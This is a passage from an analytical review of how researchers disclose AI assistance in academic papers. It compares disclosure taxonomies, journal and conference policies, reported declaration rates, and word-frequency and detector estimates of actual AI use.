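Under Weaver's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework, authors name the AI tool and then describe its use under several headings. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) lists headings including conceptualization, methodology, information collection, data analysis, interpretation, visualization, review and editing, and translation. The listed headings include editing but not drafting, which is an odd omission for a framework about tools that generate text.

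Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025) organised *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* around the tasks that people delegate to AI. The *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, an online form, sorts these tasks into eight groups: conceptualization, methodology, literature review, data management, software and automation, writing and editing, supervision, and ethics review. Authors also give the model's name and version and state who delegated the work.

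GAIDeT's standard wording includes an assurance that the tasks took place "under full human oversight", as in the sample declaration in Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy*. The City University of New York's version of the form, CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, also treats every selected task as fully supervised. The declaration would therefore include the same assurance whether an author had pasted in AI output without reading it or checked every line. GAIDeT's developers acknowledge in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, a blog post introducing the scheme, that it cannot guarantee verification. At the end of the post, they declare their own AI use in one ordinary sentence instead of the GAIDeT format, stating that they used ChatGPT-4 for translation, proofreading and editing.

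STM, a trade association of academic publishers, limited its scheme to manuscript preparation. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists nine activities: refining language, drafting text, translating, making illustrative images, visualising data, formatting data, formatting code, gathering references, and presenting AI-generated content as if it were original research data. Examples and exclusions for each make the boundaries clearer than in AID or GAIDeT. The last activity is fabrication, which STM's earlier guidelines recommended banning and which no one is likely to declare. Publishers decide whether authors must declare each of the other eight.

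The schemes differ most in scope. If a model suggested a paper's main hypothesis, the authors could declare that under conceptualization in AID or GAIDeT. STM's list has no category for it, so under that scheme they could have nothing to declare.

### One paper under three schemes

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a white paper, ends with an unusually specific free-text declaration. Its authors had used AI to help format the layout, clarify the draft and suggest phrasings, generate illustrative figures, and create or refine some of the reference entries. Here is a plausible classification of those uses:

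| Declared use | AID | GAIDeT | STM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting the layout | Review and editing, loosely | Writing and editing | Refining language, loosely |
| Clarifying text and suggesting phrasings | Review and editing | Writing and editing | Refining language, or drafting if the AI rewrote the text significantly |
| Generating illustrative figures | Visualization | No obvious group | Illustrative images |
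| Creating or refining reference entries | Information collection, or review and editing | Literature review, or writing and editing | Gathering references, if the AI suggested them |

Several of these choices depend on facts that the declaration leaves out. An AI tool that "streamlined" the draft may have cut a few words or rewritten every paragraph. One that "created" reference entries may have formatted sources the authors had already chosen or found new ones. The authors could settle this for their own paper, but someone classifying thousands of published declarations would have to guess. The white paper's declaration also mentions only "generative AI tools", so nobody could use it to complete the tool field in AID or GAIDeT.

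People behind all three schemes are now working on a common replacement. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes 18 categories, which cover research tasks such as hypothesis development as well as drafting, translation and editing. Authors would have to declare AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. They would not generally have to declare polishing or formatting, so most of the uses in the white paper could fall below the threshold. Weaver and colleagues are also consulting on whether to require authors to say when they have nothing to declare, which would make a missing declaration less ambiguous.

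### Whether two people would classify the same use alike

Nobody appears to have tested this for AID, GAIDeT or the STM list. The closest evidence comes from *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of AI rules at Australian universities. Two people independently judged what the policies implied for particular uses of AI, choosing from five categories such as "clearly prohibited" and "permitted with conditions". They agreed on 43 of 75 judgements (57.3%).

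Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa was 0.395, which implies the two would have agreed on about 29% of cases by chance. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as a potential breach and a clear prohibition. Agreement on disclosure was much higher, at 88.0% with a kappa of 0.824.

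The two coders were interpreting policies rather than describing their own use of AI, so the figures do not apply directly to self-declarations. Still, they suggest that people may agree more easily on whether something calls for disclosure than on how to classify it. A list of 18 categories could give more detail than a yes-or-no question but less reliable counts.

Published declarations are also hard to classify because authors leave out whatever seems unremarkable in their field. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) classified AI's part in information-theory papers, mostly from what their authors had disclosed, and had to infer some of the answers. These authors often described how AI had helped with discovery and verification in more detail than how it had helped to write up the results. Medical authors seem to do the opposite, judging by how often the JAMA Network declarations mentioned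 language and editing.

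## What venues ask for and what authors declare

AID, GAIDeT and the STM list are proposals. Disclosure requirements depend on the journal or conference, and most venues ask for less detail than the role lists do.

### What the rules require

Ganjavi and colleagues audited the top 100 academic publishers and the top 100 journals. According to *Where do I submit my next paper?*, 24% of the publishers and 87% of the journals had guidance on generative AI. Of those with guidance, 75% of publishers but only 43% of journals (about 37 of the 100) asked authors to declare AI use.

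Nearly all medical journals that mention AI now require authors to declare its use. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found this requirement at 96 of 97 such journals, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found it at 79 of 84. Across science as a whole, only about 70% of journals have an AI policy, according to He and Bu (2025) in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

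Journals agree much less about which uses to allow. In neurology, 77 of 97 journals let authors generate content with AI, compared with 22 of 84 in endocrinology, where another 38 prohibit it. An author who declares AI-generated content to one of those 38 admits to breaking its rules, so the prohibition discourages the declarations that editors would most want to see.

The rules are no clearer in computer science, where most research appears at conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, checked 65 leading conferences and found AI disclosure policies at 35. AI conferences were no more likely than the rest to have one (7 of 13). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has a disclosure policy, but its conference was among the 30 without one.

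Of the 35 conference policies, 29 borrow closely from those of a few professional societies, and 21 link to, mention or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The societies have each made one to four minor revisions to their policies since early 2023. ACM and the Association for Computational Linguistics explain which uses call for a declaration, while AAAI and IEEE mostly just ask authors to disclose any use. None of the four societies specifies what details a declaration should contain.

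Even a rule with an explicit threshold can be hard to apply. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) notes that many medical journals ask for a declaration if AI helped to create, review, revise or edit the text, but not if it only checked grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to fix a paragraph's grammar often rewrites the sentences too, so an author who wanted only a grammar check may end up with a use that must be declared. The JAMA Network revised its guidance in August 2026 and added a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

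The biomedical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* recently began to require a statement on AI use in every published manuscript, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The editors added that there should be no penalty for using AI.

Springer may soon make AI statements obligatory. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reported in October that the publisher had told the editorial board of one of its journals, on which De Bie sits, that all new submissions would need one by the end of the year. Springer Nature's public documents don't go that far, so De Bie's account is the only source for the deadline. *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to put an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper, but gives no deadline and does not ask for a statement from people who used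 no AI. *Springer Nature journal policies* requires disclosure only for riskier uses, such as having AI suggest a method. For low-risk uses such as polishing language, it describes disclosure as something that builds trust.

### How often authors declare AI use

Perlis and colleagues first reported that 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) submitted to JAMA Network journals up to May 2025 declared AI use. Their later journal article extends the period to the end of October 2025 and covers more than 105,000 manuscripts, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The overall rate in the article is 3.3%, rising from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. The roughly 22,000 added manuscripts must have had a rate above 5%.

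Between the two versions, the share of declarations for correcting or refining language rose from 50.0% to 67.7%. A change in authors' behaviour is unlikely to explain this, because nearly all of the roughly 1,200 additional declarations would have had to be for language. Perlis and colleagues probably sorted the statements differently the second time. For the first version, they had used an AI model, Llama 3.3, to identify the categories. Figures on what authors use AI for therefore depend partly on which person or model classifies the statements.

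The BMJ Group's 5.7% came from a question that the publisher made mandatory in April 2024. The rate rose from 4.5% that month to 7.3% in October. AlFayyad and colleagues found that 87% of the authors who declared AI use had used it to improve their writing, and 31.4% did not name the tool.

Researchers who searched published articles and preprints for declarations of AI use found similar rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,046 empirical articles. *Lexical Diffusion* (Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi, 2026) covered every original article in one eye-research journal over more than two years. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025) covered a set of Elsevier's open-access journals, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) covered medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. *What Changed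 in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) randomly sampled full texts from 256 journals. A news item from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB, 2025) reports a count for radiology.

Rates in computer science are many times higher. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find disclosure statements in papers from two 2025–26 conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and EMNLP (language technology). They found statements in 12,577 of 19,525 ICLR submissions (64%) and 1,290 of 3,216 accepted EMNLP papers (40%). On a test set of 100 papers, the model's results matched those of human readers exactly.

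The two percentages measure slightly different things. The ICLR count includes statements that deny any AI use, but these make up at most 3.5% of the statements, because the other 96.5% mention editing. So at least 62% of ICLR submissions declared some AI use. The EMNLP count comes from a checklist question about AI assistants and appears to leave out authors who ticked "yes" without describing what they had done, so the share who declared AI use was probably above 40%.

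On five days in September 2026, the Ghent mathematician De Bie checked every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory by hand and recorded any statement about AI. Of the 152 papers, 85 (55.9%) had no statement and six stated that the authors had used no AI. Eight declared AI only for tasks such as language and figures, and 53 (34.9%) declared it for the mathematics itself.

| Papers | Period | Share with a declaration | Source |
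|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier open-access articles | 2024 | 1.6% | *Patterns and Purposes* |
| Radiology articles | Reported August 2025 | 1.7% | UAB |
| Medical education articles | January–June 2025 | 2.5%, including a few denials | Ans and colleagues |
| JAMA Network submissions | August 2023–October 2025 | 3.3% | MedPage Today |
| medRxiv preprints | 2025 | 3.6% | *Em-ergence of the em-dash* |
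| Engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% | Cokyasar |
| *Ophthalmology Science* articles | January 2024–May 2026 | 4.4% | Inooka and colleagues |
| BMJ Group submissions | April–November 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| EMNLP accepted papers | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Mathematics preprints | September 2026 | 40%, or 44% with denials | De Bie |
| ICLR submissions | 2026 conference | 64%, including a few denials | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

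### Why the rates differ so much

Timing explains part of the gap, because declarations are becoming more common. In *Ophthalmology Science* they appeared in 4 of 172 articles in 2024 (2.3%), 8 of 250 in 2025 (3.2%) and 16 of 211 in the first five months of 2026 (7.6%). On medRxiv the share rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 3.6% in 2025. But timing explains little of the tenfold difference between ICLR and the JAMA Network, because authors submitted their ICLR papers in the autumn of 2025, when the JAMA Network rate was about 6%.

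Field matters more. Computer scientists know these tools best and probably use them more, and the uses also differ between fields. Medical authors mostly declare help with English, and JAMA Network declarations were more common when the corresponding author came from a country where English is not an official language. Ans and colleagues found the same tendency, with 42 of 51 statements coming from countries where English is not the native language. Medical declaration rates may therefore partly reflect who wants help with English. In 53 of the 61 mathematics papers that declared AI use, authors had used it for the mathematics itself. They may find that use harder to leave out because it is part of how they got the result.

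The wording and placement of the question also affect how often authors declare AI use. In Cokyasar's 2025 engineering sample, declarations appeared in 7.0% of articles from Elsevier, 2.2% from MDPI, 1.4% from IEEE and Wiley, and none from the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Elsevier, which gives authors a heading and model wording, accounted for four in five of all the declarations. Cokyasar concludes that this share reflects where publishers ask. Authors at the other publishers may have used AI just as much.

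Asking authors about AI use is not enough to make them declare it, though. JAMA and BMJ authors had to answer a question about it on the submission form, and about 95% declared nothing. AlFayyad and colleagues concluded that mandatory questions may have only limited value. De Bie's mathematicians were posting preprints, which may not have gone through any journal's form, yet 40% of them declared AI use. De Bie also e-mailed the authors about all 152 papers and got 33 replies. Several promised to add a statement when they revised, so some of the missing statements were apparently oversights.

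ICLR's rule for 2026 was unusually broad. Authors had to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form, and the organisers warned that they could reject papers that broke the rule. ICLR (2026) reported that enforcement relied largely on finding invented references and identifying reviews that an LLM had probably written. Authors who left out the statement ran a smaller risk than the warning implied, but they could not have known that when they submitted.

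Declaration rates also depend on whether researchers count submissions or published papers. Perlis and colleagues found that 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open* included a declaration. Of the published articles that Wolfrath and colleagues searched, 0.2% declared LLM help with the writing. Many of those articles predate the rule, but if they were spread evenly over the period, about 3,500 came out after the journal began asking, and the 15 with a declaration would still be only 0.4% of them. Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing and searched for the names of common chatbots, so they would have missed some statements. Manuscripts with a declaration were also more often rejected or withdrawn before review. Even so, many authors probably told the editors about AI use that readers never learned of.

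Authors may also copy their colleagues. ICLR statements appear in public papers, whereas JAMA Network answers go to editors, so machine-learning researchers see far more examples. The evidence for such copying is thin. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) describes a study by Gonsalves at King's Business School, where 74% of students left a mandatory AI declaration blank and interviews pointed to peer influence as one of several reasons. The study covered coursework rather than research, and some students who left the declaration blank must have used no AI.

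### What the statements contain

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about which AI uses authors should declare. Respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to declare) to 5 (always declare), three times each: with no mention of human involvement, with the author doing most of the work, and with the AI doing most of it. The average rating was 2.95, or "sometimes". Mohapatra and Pruthi then compared the ratings with what authors had declared.

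| Task | Mean rating | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly declared the uses that respondents thought least in need of declaring. Respondents' ratings of the need to declare rose by about half a point when the AI did most of a task and fell by almost as much when the author did. A list of tasks can't capture this difference, because "design the experiments" covers both an author who asked a chatbot for comments on a finished plan and one who accepted whatever plan it produced.

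Opinions varied widely among the 109 respondents. Seventy had no more than three years of research experience, and 86 worked in India or the United States. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, and acknowledge that those who answered probably already had views on the subject.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest an innocent explanation for the mismatch in the table: more people use AI for editing than for anything else, and they feel comfortable admitting it. Their method also exaggerates the gap. They told the model that extracted the statements to ignore mentions of AI in the methods or results sections unless they were part of a dedicated disclosure. For EMNLP, their instructions gave the use of GPT-4 to build a data set as an example of what not to count. Yet authors would normally describe making synthetic data in the methods section, and Springer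 Nature's guidance tells them to describe research uses of AI there. The 2% figures for synthetic data therefore leave out many papers that were open about it.

The closing declaration in Mohapatra and Pruthi's own paper covers Claude Code, which they used to write part of their software. It omits Gemini, which they used to classify nearly 14,000 statements, because the methods section describes that use at length. Anyone who counted only declarations would conclude that they had used AI only to help with some code.

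Most statements are short and vague. In the medical education journals they averaged 43 words and often used verbs such as "enhance" or "improve" without details of what had changed. Editing was the most common use (28 of 51), followed by transcribing interviews (12). Only eight articles declared more substantive uses, such as analysing data or screening studies for a review. One author group gave much more detail, reporting that ChatGPT had drafted survey questions, sorted answers into themes and written parts of the introduction, results and discussion, and quoting some of their prompts. Ans and colleagues suspect that most authors practise "safe" disclosure, naming the tool and accepting responsibility while revealing little about the work.

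How often authors state that they accept responsibility depends heavily on the form. All 28 declarations in *Ophthalmology Science*, an Elsevier journal, included this assurance, which is part of Elsevier's model wording. It appeared in only 26% of the medical education statements, 23% at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP, where authors filled in a checklist. Yet 71% of the survey respondents expected to see it. EMNLP authors were presumably as responsible as the others, so the assurance mostly reflects the template an author used.

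The clearest case of boilerplate comes from ICLR, where Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 submissions. In it, the authors declare that an LLM polished the language, deny that it had any part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and take full responsibility for the text. The 95 papers had no authors in common, and a commercial detector classified the statement as AI-generated. Finding so many identical copies of such a long passage suggests that the authors took it from a common source, whether a person or an AI first wrote it.

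The statement could still be true of all 95 papers. But an author who had used AI for the experiments could have pasted it in just as easily, so it is weak evidence about any one paper. The 95 papers account for less than 1% of the ICLR statements, though Mohapatra and Pruthi counted only exact duplicates, which misses authors who changed a few words or asked a chatbot for a new version.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a better template, in which authors list the important tasks they used AI for, the important tasks they did not, and how they checked the output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, includes an almost identical template and requires authors to complete it. Authors must now declare AI help with hypotheses, experimental design, proofs and synthetic data. For many other tasks, including drafting parts of the paper, a declaration is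 only recommended. The boundary is still unclear in places. Authors must declare that AI helped to "implement methods", but declaring that it helped to "create or edit software code" is optional, and in machine learning these are often the same thing.

### What a high declaration rate proves

A high declaration rate does prove something about the reporting rate. Subtracting D from both sides of the earlier formula for s gives

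s − D = (1 − U)(D − f) / U.

The right-hand side cannot be negative as long as f, the share of non-users who declare AI use, is no larger than D. This condition very likely holds, because it fails only if non-users declare AI use more often than users do. The reporting rate is therefore at least as high as the declaration rate. At ICLR, at least 62% of the authors who used AI declared some use of it, and this bound doesn't require an estimate of how many authors used AI. The JAMA Network's reporting rate is likewise at least 3.3%, but that bound is too low to be useful.

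A high declaration rate also sets a minimum for actual use. If every ICLR declaration of AI use was accurate, at least 62% of submissions involved AI. If 10% of non-users declared use anyway, perhaps by pasting in a stock statement, the minimum is (0.62 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 58%.

These minimums concern only whether authors used AI, not how much or for what. In nearly half of the ICLR statements, authors deny using AI for particular tasks. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted these denials, which readers would most like to verify, but had no way to check them.

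The 64% also won't be a good baseline for later years. ICLR required authors who only polished their text with a chatbot to declare it for 2026 but only encourages them to for 2027, and nearly all the 2026 statements mention editing. Because the section is now mandatory, the share of papers with a statement could approach 100% while the share declaring any AI use falls, even if authors work as they did the year before.

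## Declared AI use compared with estimated use

At ICLR, the declaration rate was high enough to set a useful minimum for the reporting rate. At most journals, only a few percent of papers carry a declaration, so researchers need a separate estimate of U, the share of papers that involved AI. They nearly always estimate it from the text. Population-level methods estimate the share of a large collection that involved AI without classifying individual papers, while document-level detectors score each text separately.

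### Estimates from word frequencies

LLMs use some words, such as "delves", "potential" and "these", more often than scientists did before 2023. If such words suddenly become more common across a million papers, the size of the rise shows roughly how many of those papers were processed by an LLM, though the word "delves" in a single paper doesn't prove that an LLM was used.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this idea to 1,194,287 open-access papers published between 2017 and 2025. They started with 379 marker words that fit any research topic and had become much more common by 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of papers that contained it, fitted a straight line to the figures for 2018–2022, and extended it to predict how common the word would have been without LLMs. In December 2025, 50%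 of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%.

The 17-point gap is a minimum, and a loose one, because some authors who used an LLM would have written "these" anyway. Let β be the share of papers written with an LLM's help, p the share of human-written papers that contain the word, and r the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it. The observed share, q, is then

q = (1 − β)·p + β·r

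and, solved for β,

β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting r to 1 gives the lowest possible value of β, (q − p) / (1 − p). For "these", that is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

A single word still gives a low figure, because many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a set, and tried sets of different sizes. As a set grows, r approaches 1 and the minimum approaches the true value. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper also contains one of its words and the calculation becomes unstable. The researchers discarded the unstable sets, took the highest remaining figure, and treated it as an estimate instead of a minimum.

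By this method, 77% of the papers published in 2025 and 89% of those published in December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing or editing. For abstracts alone, the figures were 53% and 68%. These are the newest estimates for biomedicine and are much higher than earlier ones. Kobak and other colleagues had used the simple gap to estimate that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. The new method gives 31% for that year's abstracts, though from a different collection of papers, so part of the apparent jump since 2024 comes from the change of method.

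The weakest step is predicting what authors would have written without LLMs. In a breakdown by country, which used a smaller set of marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues found that 95% of all 2025 papers contained a marker word and estimated that 68% involved LLM use. This implies that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker word without LLM use. If that share were really 90%, because authors had picked up some of the words from reading AI text, the estimate would fall to 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may be copying the style of LLMs while others avoid words common in LLM text, but they expect both effects to be small compared with direct editing. A simulation recovered the true share of LLM use to within two percentage points, but it used a known human baseline, so it did not test the prediction.

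Cokyasar ruled out one other explanation, that academic prose was becoming more formal. In engineering abstracts, 31 marker words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted, while the use of four equally formal control words, such as "moreover" and "holistic", fell by 16%. This comparison doesn't show whether people have started using the marker words on their own.

The other main population-level method compares the collection with samples of AI text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied it to 1.1 million papers and preprints. It requires two profiles of word use, one from human writing and one from text that an LLM produced. If P(x) is the probability of a piece of text x under the human profile and Q(x) its probability under the AI profile, the estimate is the value of α that maximises

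Σ log[(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)].

The result depends on which model wrote the AI samples and what prompts it received. For computer-science abstracts from early 2024, two teams using this approach estimated 18% and 35%. α is a share of text, not of papers, so a value of 20% could mean that AI wrote one in five papers entirely, or a fifth of every paper.

### How detectors score single texts

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was to an LLM and how much its sentences varied. AI text tends to be predictable and uniform, but so does the writing of careful scholars and people working in a second language, so these detectors often mislabelled their work as AI-written. Newer detectors are classifiers trained on large amounts of human and AI writing. According to *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (科技日报 [*Science and Technology Daily*], 2026), the developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, use AI to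 write counterparts to human texts and retrain the detector on the examples it gets wrong. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and combines the results into a score.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags as AI, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors and found that only Pangram could reliably catch AI text while keeping false positives to 0.5%. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran Pangram on 495 human-written articles and found no false positives, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

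Missed AI text is a bigger problem, especially when a model is new. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* removed one section from each of ten papers published in 2021 and had AI models rewrite it. Pangram classified every section by three of the models as fully AI-generated. It did so for only seven of ten abstracts by ChatGPT 5.1, which was too recent to be fully covered in Pangram's training. Epoch AI also found that Pangram missed some AI text written to imitate a particular author.

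Even a detector with no false positives or false negatives could not tell AI polishing from AI drafting. *Nature* ran Pangram on an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. She had written the first draft alone, used AI only to polish it, and then edited it again by hand. An older version of Pangram scored the article as 100% AI and the current one as 96%. The score reflects how many passages resemble AI writing, so it does not show how much of the work AI did.

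Detectors and word counts can also produce very different estimates for the same literature. She ran Pangram on papers from 13 biomedical journals and found that 12.4% of those published in 2025 had at least one flagged passage. Holzwarth and colleagues' word-count estimate for that year is 77%. The samples differ, as She's excludes methods sections and includes highly selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where flagged text was rare. But this can't explain all of the gap, because it also appears within single countries, with 32% against 85% for South Korea and 7.4% against 39% for the United States. Most of the gap probably comes from what the methods count. A paper with a few AI-edited sentences adds to the word counts but may contain no passage that Pangram would flag.

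Estimates based on a paper's text miss AI use that doesn't change the prose. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched economics working papers for AI declarations and ran a detector on their text. Of the declarations with enough detail to tell, about four in five covered coding, data work, literature search or analysis, not just writing. The detector flagged only about one in seven papers with a declaration, and about one in eight of the papers it flagged had a declaration.

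Treating the detector as the reference standard would give a reporting rate of 12.5%, but this ignores papers that declared AI use the detector missed. For every 100 papers with a declaration, the detector flagged about 114 papers, and about 14 papers were in both groups. If every paper in either group involved AI, about 200 papers used AI and 100 of them declared it, so the reporting rate could be as high as 50%. It would be lower if other papers used AI but were neither flagged nor declared. A detector is therefore a poor reference standard for declarations of AI use in research, as opposed to writing.

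### He and Bu's 40-to-1 ratio

He and Bu made the most widely reported comparison between declared and estimated use. They examined 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking and 5,235,012 papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to declare AI use, 27 prohibited AI-generated writing and two allowed AI without requiring a declaration. One of those two explained that its editors had no consistent way to screen for AI. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529 journals.

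He and Bu then estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts with Liang's method, using only adjectives. The estimated share rose from 2023 onwards at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, measured in logarithms, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). Two other word-based methods gave very similar trends, but they rely on much the same vocabulary and would share many of the same errors. They also ran a commercial detector on 30 abstracts a month, and its results matched less closely.

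The parallel growth is weaker evidence that the policies failed than the paper's title, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, implies. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare journals before and after adoption. Nearly 800 more journals required declarations by October 2025, and many policies may have been too new to affect papers already in preparation. The policies were also unlikely to reduce AI use, because 96.8% of the journals that required a declaration allowed AI for writing and editing.

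He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) that declared AI help with writing. The declaration rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high, or around 17%. Two-thirds of the declarations came from journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is no sign here that policies made authors more likely to declare.

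### Testing the ratio

He and Bu describe the ratio as one declaration for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that AI use was admitted in only one in 40 suspected papers. But Liang's method estimates a share of text across a whole group and gives no grounds for suspecting any single paper, so He and Bu had no list of suspected papers to check for declarations. Their 17% is a share of text, so if authors typically used AI for only part of an abstract, more than 17% of papers involved AI.

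The declaration rate has larger problems. The full-text sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% means at most 19 declarations. He and Bu counted only declarations of help with writing, which would leave out most of the economics declarations that Fourie found. They report searching methods and acknowledgements sections. Their software also had patterns for other section headings, such as "AI declaration", but these don't match Elsevier's standard heading, which starts with "Declaration of generative AI". The software may have missed those statements or read them as part of the section before. It could not have found declarations made only on a submission form, which is where the JAMA Network and BMJ journals ask for them.

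The sample also favoured papers that were free to download. Journals in which more than three-quarters of the articles were open access supplied two-thirds of the full texts but published only 27% of all the papers. Cokyasar's declaration rate of 3.7% for engineering articles in 2025 came from a sample that included subscription articles. Most of those declarations were in Elsevier journals, so a sample with few Elsevier articles would miss them.

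The table divides two estimates of AI use by two declaration rates. Counting papers instead of text would raise estimated use and therefore the ratio, but a more complete search for declarations would raise the declaration rate and lower the ratio.

| Estimated use | Declaration rate 0.43% (He and Bu) | Declaration rate 3.7% (Cokyasar) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of text in abstracts (He and Bu) | 40 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
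| 77% of full papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 179 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

None of these is a proper estimate, because the studies cover different fields and periods. But the spread shows that 40 to 1 is imprecise and could be too high or too low. The general conclusion still holds, since even the lowest ratio would mean that about four in five users did not declare their AI use.

Any ratio of declared to estimated AI use goes out of date quickly. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that a search of the Web of Science database found 1,221 papers with a visible AI declaration up to August 2024. The same search a year later found 4,647.

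### The cancer-research journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) could make a better comparison because it had both the declarations and the text of the same manuscripts. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* used the detector Pangram to score 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals between 2021 and 2024. Of the 18,467 submitted before ChatGPT's release, Pangram wrongly flagged 40 (0.22%). In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) and 10% of methods sections. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts were flagged by mistake.

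The share of flagged abstracts ranged from 12% at some journals to 33% at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have submitted flagged text. Editors rejected flagged manuscripts without review much more often than unflagged ones, wherever the authors worked. In late 2023, AACR also banned reviewers from using AI. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 and then began to rise again, so the ban seems to have had only a brief effect. Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26%.

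*AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, in *Nature*, describes a later set of 7,177 manuscripts submitted between January and June 2025. Pangram flagged 36% of them, while authors declared AI use in 9%. AACR required authors to state at submission whether they had used AI.

About 2,584 manuscripts were flagged and about 646 had a declaration. Even if every manuscript with a declaration was also flagged, only about 25% of the flagged manuscripts declared AI use. This matches *Nature*'s statement, quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), that under 25% of authors disclosed their use.

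The overlap between flagged and declared manuscripts was probably smaller. In the *JAMA Network Open* articles that Wolfrath and colleagues studied, the detector flagged only 6 of the 15 with a declaration. At that rate, about 258 of the flagged AACR manuscripts, or 10%, would have had a declaration. The other 388 declarations would have come from authors whose AI use the detector missed. Of the 2,972 manuscripts that were either flagged or declared, 22% would then have had a declaration. The reporting rate could therefore be close to a quarter even if only a tenth of flagged authors declared AI use. It could not be much higher unless many flags were wrong, and the false-positive rate given earlier implies only about 16 wrong flags.

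This is the strongest evidence of under-declaration in journals, because the two measurements cover the same papers and the errors are too small to matter much. But it covers only one publisher in one field. The 25% reporting rate is also a maximum, since any AI use that was neither flagged nor declared would lower it.

### Papers with leftover chatbot phrases

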